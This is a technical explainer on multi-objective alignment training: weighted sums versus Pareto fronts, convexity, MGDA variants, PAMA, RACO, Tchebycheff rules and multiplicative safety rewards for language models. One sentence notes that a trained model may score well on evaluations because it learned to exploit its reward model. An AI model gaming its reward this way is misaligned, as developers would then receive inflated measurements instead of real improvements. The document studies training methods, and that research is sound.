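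Language models usually give random outputs, but developers can remove the randomness after training by having the model pick the most probable token at each step. A model that gave A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time would then always give A, and its average rewards would change from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0). Developers can have good reasons to do this. Grand-Clément notes that random policies may be hard to explain in healthcare, where two patients in the same condition could get different treatments. If treating like cases alike is one of the objectives, the proof of convexity fails, because consistency is not an average of scores for individual responses.

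Even a deterministic language model can do something close to mixing, because it answers many prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts, each with possible responses like A, B and C. A model that always gives A on 500 of them and C on the other 500 averages (0.5, 0.5), and other splits can bring the average within 0.001 of any point on the line. The submarine can't do this because every game starts from the same square.

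Differences between prompts also let the weights adjust the trade-off more finely. A frank answer adds a lot of helpfulness for a little harm on some prompts, and a little helpfulness for a lot of harm on others. A small change in the weights then changes the best response only on prompts where the top responses had nearly equal weighted scores, so the average rewards move gradually. A dent in the average rewards is therefore less likely for a model with varied prompts than for an agent with a single task.

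### Networks that can't represent the mixture

The proof also assumes that the developer can choose any distribution over responses, whereas a network can produce only some of them. Suppose a model writes two paragraphs, each either frank or cautious, and can't take the first into account when it writes the second. Two frank paragraphs score (1, 0) and two cautious ones score (0, 1). One of each contradict each other and score zero on both goals. If each paragraph is frank with probability x, the average rewards are

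J₁ = x², J₂ = (1 − x)²

At x = 0.5 the model averages (0.25, 0.25), half of what an equal mixture of the two consistent responses would achieve. The weighted sum is w x² + (1 − w)(1 − x)², the same expression as in the first worked example of a convex front. In that example it was a loss whose minimum moved smoothly with the weight, but here it is a reward whose maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1. The front is dented and only its ends are supported, even though the model's outputs are random.

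A real language model doesn't have this limitation, because its second paragraph can depend on its first. It may have others, especially if it is small or if the developer trains only a few of its parameters. Limited capacity can create trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach, as Hu and colleagues proved for simple linear networks. How often this happens in large models is unknown, since nobody can list all the distributions that a large network can represent.

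A developer who doubts that one network can represent a mixture can keep two models and choose between them at random for each request. This achieves every point on the line between them exactly, but the developer has to store and run both. Averaging their parameters, as Rewarded Soups does, takes less memory and compute but may give a point below the line.

### The utility of an average and the average utility

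Even a perfect mixture may not be what anyone wants. An equal mixture of A and C beats B on both average rewards, but half of its responses score zero for harmlessness and the other half score zero for helpfulness.

Let u be a utility function, which gives a single value to each combination of rewards. There are two ways to apply it to a policy with random outputs:

- **Utility of the average:** u(average of r). Average each reward over all responses, then apply u once.
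- **Average utility:** average of u(r). Apply u to each response, then average the results.

A function u can score the average returns, which researchers call scalarised expected returns, or it can score the returns of each run before averaging, which they call the expected scalarised return. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) defines the expected scalarised return as the expected value of a non-linear function of the accumulated rewards. If u is a weighted sum, the two quantities are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can differ only if u is not linear.

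Suppose a response is acceptable, with a utility of 1, if it scores at least 0.3 on both goals, and otherwise has a utility of 0. The last policy in the table includes a useless response, D, which scores zero on both goals:

| Policy | Average rewards | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 1 |
| Always C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
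| Half A, half C | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Half B, a quarter each A and C | (0.45, 0.45) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 70% B, 30% D | (0.28, 0.28) | 0 | 0.7 |

The equal mixture of A and C meets the first criterion without ever giving an acceptable response, while the last policy fails it even though 70% of its responses are acceptable.

By the second criterion, mixing never helps. A mixture's average utility lies between the utilities of the responses it contains, so always giving the best of them is at least as good. B is then the best policy. The convexity of the average rewards doesn't help the developer find it, because no weights on helpfulness and harmlessness make B the best response. Similarly, a submarine captain who needs at least 50 points of treasure within 15 steps can meet both targets on average by alternating between the first and last treasures, but can meet them on a single voyage only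 by collecting the treasure worth 50.

Average utility is easy to train for when each response gets its rewards only once it is complete, because the developer can calculate u(r) for each response and use it as the reward. Training is harder when rewards arrive during a task. The utility of a total is not the sum of the utilities of its parts, and Hayes and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning methods rely on adding rewards up. The best next action may then depend on the rewards the agent has already received, so Peng and colleagues make the policy depend on the time and the rewards accumulated so far. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) combined a non-linear rule with an algorithm that also takes the accumulated rewards as input, and found policies in the dented part of Deep Sea Treasure's front.

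### Which criterion suits alignment

The utility of the average makes sense when the consequences of many responses add up before anyone judges them. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) gives the example of a traffic signal controller, which runs many times and has to route traffic well overall, so a single good configuration of the lights isn't enough. The cost of running a language model also adds up this way. A company with a fixed token budget cares about the average length of responses, so a short answer to one user can offset a long answer to another. The same is true of the earlier company whose staff could deal with ten dangerous answers a week, because their workload depends on the total.

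Average utility makes more sense when each response has to be good in itself. Needlessly refusing one user doesn't protect another who gets dangerous instructions. Likewise, a correct proof that nobody can follow and a clear proof that is wrong can't replace one that is both correct and clear. Most qualities that developers want from an assistant seem to be at least partly of this kind, because each user sees only a few of its responses.

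Not every harm requires a non-linear utility. The two criteria agree where a constant exchange rate is right, as it may be for counting injuries. They disagree when there is a threshold, as in the table, or when one quality is worth little without another.

What the developer averages over also matters. For an agent that works on a task for hours, the relevant total may be the whole task, so a cautious step can make up for a risky one. For a tutor, it may be all the lessons with one student. Averaging over all users is most convenient because training measures that average, but it can also hide the most variation in what people receive.

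In the earlier example with the KL penalty, both average rewards rise while the share of acceptable responses falls. The reference model gives A, B and C equally often, so its average reward is 0.47 on each goal, and 33% of its responses are acceptable under the 0.3 rule. Training with equal weights and β = 0.1 raises both averages to 0.48 but reduces the acceptable share to 16%. With β = 0.05, both averages rise to 0.49 and the acceptable share falls to 6%. A developer who tracked only the averages would see improvement on both goals and miss this decline. Recording how often a single response meets both thresholds would reveal it.

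## Do weights fail because of geometry or because of training?

When a weighted sum produces a disappointing model, the cause may be the shape of the Pareto front or the training. If the front has a dent, further training with fixed weights won't reach the compromises inside it. If training stopped short of the best weighted sum, a better optimiser or learning rate may be enough. Most results in papers on new alignment methods suggest that training is the cause, although the papers often blame dents.

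### A test for telling them apart

Suppose a developer trains one model with positive fixed weights and another with a new method, and the new model is better on every objective. The new model must then also have a higher weighted sum under those weights, whatever the shape of the Pareto front. The fixed-weight model therefore fell short because training did not reach the highest available sum.

The new model doesn't even have to dominate. It is enough that it has a higher weighted sum at the weights the developer used.

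The new model is evidence of a geometric failure if no known model dominates it and it lies on the worse side of a straight line between two fixed-weight models. By the earlier proof, for any weights, one of those two models has a better weighted sum than the new model, so even perfect training with fixed weights would not produce it.

For example, suppose weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produced a model with rewards (0.9, 0.2), and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 produced (0.2, 0.9). At its own weights, each has a sum of 0.76. At equal weights, both have 0.55. A new method could then produce any of these models:

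| New model | Sum at 0.8 and 0.2 | Sum at equal weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.3) | 0.82 | 0.63 | Training failed at 0.8 and 0.2 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | 0.78 | 0.75 | Training failed at 0.8 and 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | The developer hasn't tried equal weights |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Geometry |

In the third case, the developer should train with equal weights before deciding on the cause. If that run ends at one of the two old models, training has failed there too, because (0.6, 0.6) has a better sum than either of them.

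Noise can distort the results of this test. Two runs with the same weights rarely end at the same point, so a method that wins by a small margin in one run may have won by chance.

The argument also applies only to the quantity that training optimises, including any KL penalty, on the training prompts. Published comparisons usually report other measures, such as accuracy on new problems or a judge's preferences. A model can score better on these and still have a worse training sum, perhaps because the other model learned to exploit the reward model. Such a result would reflect neither a dent nor a failure to optimise. Computing the training sum for both models would show whether this is the case, but few papers report it.

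Finally, a model that looks undominated may turn out to be dominated by a better-trained one. A dent in the frontier also doesn't matter if the developer cares only about average rewards and can mix the two fixed-weight models on either side of it at random.

### The dispute over multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network performs several tasks, debated this question before it became a topic in alignment. Many believed that a weighted sum works badly when the tasks' gradients conflict, and from about 2018 they proposed optimisers that handle each task's gradient separately.

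In 2022, two groups challenged these optimisers. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*) added the losses with equal weights and used standard single-task techniques to stabilise training and regularise the network (discourage it from fitting the training data too closely). This matched or beat the specialised optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement learning tests, without the extra memory and time that separate gradients require. Their analysis suggested that many of the optimisers act partly as regularisers. If so, an optimiser could do better on new data without finding a lower training loss.

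In large experiments on language and vision tasks, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that specialised multi-task optimisers achieved nothing that ordinary training on a weighted sum could not. They also pointed to common training mistakes that can make results look worse than they should. We would expect these findings if earlier papers had compared new methods with badly tuned weighted sums. The findings don't prove that weighted sums can reach every trade-off, since the specialised optimisers might have missed the same ones. Xin and colleagues left open whether networks trained on weighted sums can fail to reach parts of the Pareto front.

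#### A network with one shared feature

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) shows that geometry can keep fixed weights from reaching some trade-offs in a simple network with two linear layers, the first shared by all tasks and the second with a separate output for each. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. With fewer units, lowering one task's loss can raise another's.

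Take a shared layer with one unit. The network reduces each input to a single number, and each task multiplies that number by its own coefficient. Let ŷᵢ be the list of best linear predictions for task i, and let s be a list of the same length that holds the shared number for each example, scaled to length 1. Minimising task i's loss is then the same as maximising

(ŷᵢ · s)²

The square appears because a task's coefficient can be negative, so a feature that points exactly the wrong way is as useful as one that points the right way.

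Hu and colleagues proved that weights can select every Pareto-optimal network of this kind if it is possible to reverse the signs of some of the ŷᵢ so that no two are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the front, they also proved that weights miss some trade-offs if no such reversal is possible. With two tasks, it is always possible. With three, it is impossible exactly when the product of the three correlations is negative, because reversing one task's sign flips the signs of two correlations and leaves the product unchanged. A similar condition, on the inverse of the correlation matrix, applies when the shared layer has one unit fewer than there are tasks.

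Suppose three tasks have best predictions of equal length, and every pair has a correlation of −0.2. The most balanced network captures 36% of each task's best prediction, measured by squared length. Three other networks each capture 60% of two tasks and nothing of the third, with a different task neglected each time, so on average they capture 40% of every task. Whatever the weights, at least one of these three has a higher weighted total than the balanced network, so no weights can select the balanced one, even though no single network dominates it.

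Hu and colleagues propose mixing networks by choosing one at random for each prediction. An even mixture of the three lopsided networks would achieve the 40% average, but each set of predictions would come from a network that ignores one of the tasks.

If the signs of the correlations were independent coin flips, the condition would hold with probability 1/2 for three tasks, 1/8 for four tasks and 1/64 for five tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude from a similar calculation that it generally fails in practice. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, because people usually train one network on tasks they expect to be related, and tasks that all correlate positively satisfy the condition.

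#### 100,000 sets of weights

Hu and colleagues also tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in a robot arm from positions, velocities and accelerations. They used three of the seven torques, for which the condition fails, and a shared layer with one unit. They fitted 100,000 networks with randomly chosen task weights. The results clustered near the corners of the front, where the network does well on one task, and along parts of the edges, where it does well on two, leaving a large central region empty. Two specialised optimisers, MGDA and a faster variant, each found a balanced network in that region. Repeating the experiment from other starting points gave similar results.

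This is the clearest evidence of a geometric failure in a trained network. Untried weights are unlikely to explain the failure, because 100,000 weight vectors were tested. Poor training is also unlikely to explain it, because a known formula gives the best possible weighted sum for a linear network of this kind.

Hu and colleagues' proofs cover only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs, with shared layers of just two sizes. They considered Xin and colleagues' experiments valuable and did not try to refute them, and they noted that no theory yet explains why weighted sums work so well in large networks. Spare capacity is a plausible reason, since a wide enough network can satisfy every task at once. It would help less in alignment. Each task in multi-task learning has its own output, but a chat assistant's helpfulness and brevity are properties of the same response, and even a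 larger network can give that response only one length.

### A direction that improves every objective

MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, was the starting point for many of the specialised optimisers. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, describe how it works. At each step it finds the weights, non-negative and adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

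minimise ‖c₁g₁ + … + cₖgₖ‖

where gᵢ is the gradient of loss i. If the shortest combination has length zero, no small step lowers every loss, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, a small step against the combined gradient lowers every loss, and no other direction does more for the loss that falls least.

In the earlier example with L₁ = a² and L₂ = (a + b)², the gradients at a = 1, b = −2 were (2, 0) and (−2, −2). Equal weights combine them into (0, −1), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers L₂ but leaves L₁ unchanged. MGDA sets the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives (0.4, −0.8), and both losses then fall at the same rate.

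MGDA can reach unsupported points because it stops wherever the gradients cancel under some weights, even if another point scores better under those weights. On the quarter circle, the gradients oppose each other at every point along the front, so MGDA can stop at any of them. If a slight disturbance moves the model off the balanced point at 45°, gradient descent with equal weights carries it further away, while MGDA does not.

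For the same reason, the developer can't specify which compromise MGDA finds. With L₁ = x² and L₂ = (1 − x)², MGDA ends at x = 1 if it starts at x = 5, ends at x = 0 if it starts at x = −3, and stays at x = 0.3 if it starts there. All three results are Pareto optimal, and the starting point alone determines which one MGDA reaches.

MGDA's weights also depend heavily on the gradients' lengths. If two gradients are at right angles and one is ten times as long, the shorter one gets 99% of the weight. A short gradient often belongs to an objective that training has nearly satisfied, so MGDA may give most of the weight to the objective that least needs improvement.

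#### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas and colleagues at Genentech tried to correct this by dividing each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights. A loss divided by the length of its gradient roughly estimates the distance to that loss's minimum, so objectives that seem further from their minimum get more weight. They then applied these weights to the original gradients.

That last step gives up MGDA's guarantee that every loss will fall. Suppose one loss is 1 with gradient (1, 0), and another is 10 with gradient (−8, 6). After the division both gradients have length 1, so each gets a weight of 0.5. With those weights, the original gradients combine into (−3.5, 3), and a step in the opposite direction raises the first loss. This may rarely matter for DPO, where every objective's loss starts at log 2 if training starts from the reference model.

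Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tested MGDA-Decoupled on two losses with the same minimum, one shaped like a simple bowl and the other like a steep valley that follows a circle. MGDA-Decoupled came close to the minimum in 265 steps. Equal fixed weights also came close, but took 1,201 steps. Ordinary MGDA got stuck in the valley, where the second loss's gradient almost vanishes and therefore receives nearly all the weight. Because one point minimises both losses, the front is a single point, and its geometry can't explain these differences.

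They then trained two small language models with DPO on four objectives: following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best available answers in the dataset. The score for each objective was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Objective | Gemma-2-2b, equal weights | Gemma-2-2b, MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen2.5-0.5B, equal weights | Qwen2.5-0.5B, MGDA-Decoupled |
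|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 5.9 | 6.6 | −53.4 | −52.0 |
| Honesty | 5.2 | 5.6 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Helpfulness | 19.1 | 19.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Truthfulness | 11.9 | 12.2 | −51.7 | −51.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled led on every objective, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues rightly conclude that this suggests a point closer to the Pareto front, which is an improvement in training. But fixed weights did about as well. Most of the leads were under one percentage point, and the significance tests compared each method only with the untrained model. The objectives also overlapped, and a strong KL penalty pulled all four gradients in the same direction, so the gradients may have conflicted too little for the method to help much.

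#### PAMA

Computing a separate gradient for each objective takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this with PAMA, which applies MGDA's rule to advantages instead of gradients. An advantage is a single number, so the shortest combination is easy to find. PAMA first sets negative advantages to zero. The combined advantage is then the smallest of the individual ones, and it is zero if the response did worse than expected on any objective.

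When GPT-2 was trained to write film reviews that were positive and long, PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, while a fixed weighted sum scored 1.62 and 1.23. PAMA's model scored higher on both goals, so it also had a higher weighted sum than the model trained to maximize that sum. Training had therefore stopped short of the best value. The training curves come from eight runs, so luck is a less likely explanation here than in most of these comparisons.

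The result on LLaMA-2 7B, from a single run of each method, is harder to read. He and Maghsudi trained the model to give harmless and long answers, and describe PAMA as balancing the two goals successfully:

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA-UB, a cheaper version of MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |

None of the three models dominates another, and PAMA has the lowest length reward. But at the fixed-weight model's level of harmlessness, the line between PAMA and MGDA-UB is at a length reward of about 7.8, well above the fixed-weight model's 5.35. So whatever the weights, either PAMA or MGDA-UB has a better weighted sum than the fixed-weight model. Leaving aside noise and the KL penalty, this too was a failure of training.

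PAMA did much worse on maths. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version, because the original code was not public, and used it to train Qwen3-8B for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The trained model's accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.38 and its answers averaged over 1,900 tokens, whereas fixed weights under GRPO gave an accuracy of about 0.83 with 700 tokens. The likely cause is PAMA's rule for combining advantages. A correct answer that is longer than average has a combined advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If few answers are above average on all three goals, training hardly changes the model.

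### Staying close to the weighted gradient

RACO, the method of Chen and colleagues, lets the developer keep a weight vector. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent, which adds to the weighted gradient g₀ the earlier correction for the worst-served objective. The step is

g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G/‖G‖

where G is another combination of the objectives' gradients and c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. Chen and colleagues found that on language models the correction tended to favour the objective with the smaller weight too much, which is why they cap its coefficients.

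Because c is less than 1, the correction is always shorter than g₀, so a small enough step still lowers the weighted loss. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the fixed weighted loss is zero wherever RACO settles. RACO therefore changes the path of training but settles only at points where ordinary gradient descent on the same sum could also stop. On the quarter circle it would end up at one end, as fixed weights do. Any advantage it has over fixed weights comes from better training.

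The first experiments used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. On 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the objectives disagreed. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the trained model preferred the right summary for each objective, on a scale from 0 to 1. On pairs where the objectives disagree, the two scores always add up to 1, so a model can raise their total only on the remaining pairs. With unequal weights, the weighted sum generally improved the objective with the larger weight and harmed the other, while RACO improved both. Across five weight vectors, RACO also had the better Pareto front on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

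The safety results are less one-sided. GPT-5.1 compared the answers of the two methods' models, giving priority to harmlessness. These are the percentages of comparisons that RACO won against the weighted sum:

| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | Qwen3-4B, base | Gemma3-4B, instruction-tuned | Gemma3-4B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 59.0 |
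| 0.8 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 70.5 |

RACO won more than half of the comparisons in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the instruction-tuned Gemma model did slightly better with plain fixed weights. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/166, so each probably comes from 166 comparisons or fewer. With that few, chance alone could produce a win rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%. Chen and colleagues also tuned c, a setting that the weighted sum doesn't have, for each family of models.

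### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues proposed two ways to change the rewards during training, and justified both by saying that fixed weights can't reach non-convex parts of the front.

The first, hypervolume-guided weighting, keeps the user's weights and multiplies the total reward by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest model adds to the set of best models so far, measured on validation problems. If the latest model adds nothing, the multiplier is 0.5, and it rises towards 2 as the gain grows. Since it multiplies every objective equally, the exchange rates never change. The method can speed training up or slow it down, but it can't make an unsupported point best.

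Hypervolume guidance should have even less effect with GRPO, because a common multiplier cancels out of the advantages. Yet with accuracy-focused weights, the hypervolume-guided GRPO run had an accuracy of 0.850 with 619 tokens, while the fixed-weight run had 0.832 with 701. If Lu and colleagues used the standard form of GRPO, differences of this size are mostly noise between runs. Across three training algorithms and three weight vectors, the method beat fixed weights on all three goals in four of nine cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

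The second method changes the weights themselves. At each step it multiplies weight i by exp(η Iᵢ/μ) and then normalises the weights. Here η is the learning rate, μ controls how fast the weights move, and

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₖ)

so an objective gains weight if its gradient is long or agrees with the others. Lu and colleagues derive this rule by asking which weights would most improve the plain, unweighted sum of the objectives after the next step. The rule therefore pursues the best equal-weight total, which is a supported point by definition.

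This method can also do the opposite of MGDA. With gradients of (2, 0) and (−2, −2), I₁ is 0 and I₂ is 4, so it moves weight to the second objective, whereas MGDA gave more weight to the first. If the weights reach 0.4 and 0.6, the next step raises the first loss.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on competition maths problems with Qwen3-8B. The next table gives the GRPO results, averaged over the undominated checkpoints of each run. It also includes the fixed-weight runs from the hypervolume experiment, which used the same weights with different training settings:

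| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy-focused, same settings | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Balanced, same settings | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Efficiency-focused, same settings | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy-focused, other settings | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| Balanced, other settings | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| Efficiency-focused, other settings | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

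With the same settings, gradient-based weighting did at least as well as every fixed-weight run on all three goals, and better on two or more. By the test, those fixed-weight runs had not reached their highest possible weighted sums. Results with a different learning-rate schedule and different update clipping confirm this. These changes shortened fixed-weight answers by 130 to 192 tokens, and the best fixed-weight run then nearly matched the gradient-based one.

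The pattern was similar with REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm. Gradient-based weighting dominated the fixed-weight runs with the same settings. It scored 0.802 for accuracy and 0.868 for clarity, using 1,202 tokens. With the other settings, fixed efficiency-focused weights were slightly less accurate, at 0.778, but used 676 tokens and scored 0.985 for clarity. With a third algorithm, RLOO, the efficiency-focused weights were more accurate than the gradient-based method even with the same settings, at 0.830 against 0.820.

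The changes in the weights also suggest that the path of training mattered. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, below its share in any of the fixed vectors, yet the answers became shorter. Lu and colleagues explain that conciseness is quick to learn, so it needs little weight afterwards. Training with the final weights from the start would test whether the path mattered. If this gave the same model, developers could use those weights throughout, but if it gave a worse one, changing the weights would have helped training find a better model.

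Reweighting runs took an average of 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method, even though reweighting computed the separate gradients only in the model's middle layers. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers always reduced accuracy, so Lu and colleagues' methods helped little. Those models may have been close to a real trade-off between length and accuracy, where better training helps less.

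### When both kinds of failure seem to occur

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, tries to separate the two causes in models that take the user's weights as input, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. It distinguishes an optimisation gap, in which conflicting gradients make the model's behaviour fragmented as the weights change, from a geometric gap, in which the weighted sum can't recover non-convex parts of the front. Addressing only one gap was not enough in its experiments, so the paper evaluates meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly, together with a rule for combining the objectives that takes the front's shape into account.

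A geometric gap is surprising here, because a policy that can represent any mixture has a convex front for its average rewards. One possible cause is that a single model handling every weight vector may lack the capacity to represent the best policy for each, so its front could have dents that the front of separately trained models would not have.

Missing compromises in the middle aren't enough to establish a dent, because poor training or a small KL penalty can leave the same gap. A developer who has found a model inside the gap, by any method, could continue training it with the weights that give its two neighbours equal totals, as in the earlier check for flat stretches. If the model's total rises above the neighbours' while the model stays near the middle, the earlier runs missed a compromise that weights can select. If the model drifts to a neighbour, that would again suggest a dent.

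## Combining rules that are not sums

A developer who finds a real dent in the front, and who can't or won't mix models, has to combine the objectives in another way. The alternatives also turn several numbers into one, but their level curves, along which the combined score stays constant, have different shapes. A weighted sum has straight level curves, and a straight line can't touch the bottom of a dent without first cutting through the front on either side. A curve that bends or has a corner can sometimes touch the bottom without cutting through the front.

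### The Tchebycheff rule

The Tchebycheff rule takes its name from the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev and depends only on the objective that is doing worst. The developer picks an ideal point z, which has the best possible value of each loss or a slightly better one, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

max over i of wᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ)

With two losses, each level curve is a horizontal and a vertical line that meet at a corner, and the better points lie below and to the left. Chiu (2025) notes in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* that such a corner can touch a front of any shape.

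The quarter circle L₁ = cos θ, L₂ = sin θ shows the difference. Let z = (0, 0) and let w be the weight on L₁. As θ rises, w cos θ falls and (1 − w) sin θ rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at tan θ = w/(1 − w).

| Weight on L₁ | Best θ | L₁ | L₂ | Losses a weighted sum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14° | 0.97 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| 0.4 | 34° | 0.83 | 0.55 | (1, 0) |
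| 0.5 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| 0.6 | 56° | 0.55 | 0.83 | (0, 1) |
| 0.8 | 76° | 0.24 | 0.97 | (0, 1) |

Equal weights now select the balanced model, which no weighted sum could. The weights now set the ratio of the shortfalls wherever the weighted shortfalls can be made equal, and they no longer set an exchange rate. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, L₁ ends up a quarter of L₂.

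To prove that the rule reaches every Pareto-optimal point, let P be Pareto optimal and let z be lower than P on every loss.

1. Give each objective the weight 1/(Pᵢ − zᵢ), so that all of P's weighted shortfalls equal 1.
2. A model that scores 1 or less has no weighted shortfall above 1, so none of its losses is higher than P's.
3. Since P is Pareto optimal, that model must have the same losses as P. P therefore has the best score, and no model with different losses ties with it.

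The proof holds for a front of any shape, including one with dents or gaps. But step 1 uses P's losses to set the weights, so a developer who doesn't yet know P can't calculate them. *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) makes the same point and credits the result to Choo and Atkins (1983).

The rule can also return a model that is only weakly Pareto optimal. In the earlier example, two models shared the lowest possible harm of 1 but had length losses of 1 and 3. With an ideal point of (0, 0) and weights of 0.8 on harm and 0.2 on length, they tie because the largest weighted shortfall is 0.8 for both. Ties can be broken by comparing the second-largest shortfalls or by adding a small multiple, ρ, of the weighted sum. *DPRM* (2026), which scores generated samples on several scientific properties, includes such a term to break ties in favour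 of the better average. The term tilts the sides of the corner, so a large ρ can again put some trade-offs out of reach. On the quarter circle with equal weights, the balanced model is best only while ρ is below about 0.71.

The trade-off depends on the ideal point as well as the weights. If the developer sets the ideal value of L₁ to −1 instead of 0, equal weights select the end of the quarter circle where L₁ is zero. Nobody knows the best possible value of a learned reward, so developers usually estimate it during training, and the trade-off changes whenever the estimate changes.

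Chiu points out that training is also harder, because the developer has to minimise a maximum. Each step of gradient descent uses only the gradient of the worst objective. Near the balanced model on the quarter circle, the worst objective changes from one step to the next, so the model zigzags.

### Smoothing the corner

The smooth Tchebycheff rule replaces the maximum with

μ log Σ exp( wᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ)/μ )

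The gradient of the smooth score is Σ pᵢwᵢ∇Lᵢ, where pᵢ is objective i's share of the sum of exponentials. Each step therefore follows a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, but the weights shift towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) notes that, with m objectives, the smooth score stays within μ log m of the exact one. The smooth score also rises with every loss that has a positive weight, so a dominated model can never be its true minimiser, and the ties between weakly optimal models disappear.

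*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the rule approaches the plain weighted sum as μ grows. A large μ therefore removes the rule's advantage over a sum. On the quarter circle with equal weights, the balanced model scores best only if μ is below about 0.27. Above that, the two ends score best, as they do under a sum. A developer who picks μ for stable training may lose the compromises that the rule was meant to reach.

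Smoothing also helps on flat parts of the Pareto front, where a weighted sum leaves every point tied. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that if the achievable set is a convex polytope, then with smoothing each vector of positive weights has exactly one best combination of rewards, and every Pareto-optimal combination is best for some such vector.

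Fronts with gaps remain difficult in practice. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to divide a simulated city's resources according to the user's weights, using the smooth rule as the reward. They consider this rule more robust to dents than weighted sums, but the model still struggled where the front had both dents and gaps. In one problem, an objective's score stayed at zero until production passed a threshold, and the model often wasted resources on that objective without reaching the threshold.

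Those results were dominated, so they can't have been the smooth rule's true optima. The network is the likelier cause, because its behaviour tends to change gradually with the objective weights even when the best allocation jumps. Similarly, Shah and Jeewa used simpler methods with 11 weight vectors and found several points on a dented front that sums had missed, but not the whole front.

### Multiplying scores

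The best-known recent alternative to a sum is simpler. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 on safety-related prompts, it multiplied two scores:

r = h · s

Here s runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) presents this reward, which depends on what the answer contains, as a replacement for training models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. An answer can score on h directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

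The level curves of a product are hyperbolas, and the exchange rate varies along them. A small gain in safety is worth h/s times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For a response with h = 0.8 and s = 0.4, safety counts twice as much as helpfulness, and if the scores are swapped, it counts half as much. So the product puts more weight on whichever score is lower.

For the earlier responses A (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1), the products of the two scores are 0, 0.16 and 0, so the product rule selects B, which no weighted sum does. But the product rule misses some points too. If A becomes (0.9, 0.2) and C becomes (0.2, 0.9), each has a product of 0.18, which is higher than B's 0.16. Weights in a product have to be exponents, as in h^a · s^(1−a), because multiplying a score by a constant scales every product equally. The logarithm of this weighted product is a weighted sum of log h and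 log s, and on that scale B lies below the line between A and C, so no choice of weights selects B. The Tchebycheff rule with an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights would still select B, because its largest shortfall is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the others.

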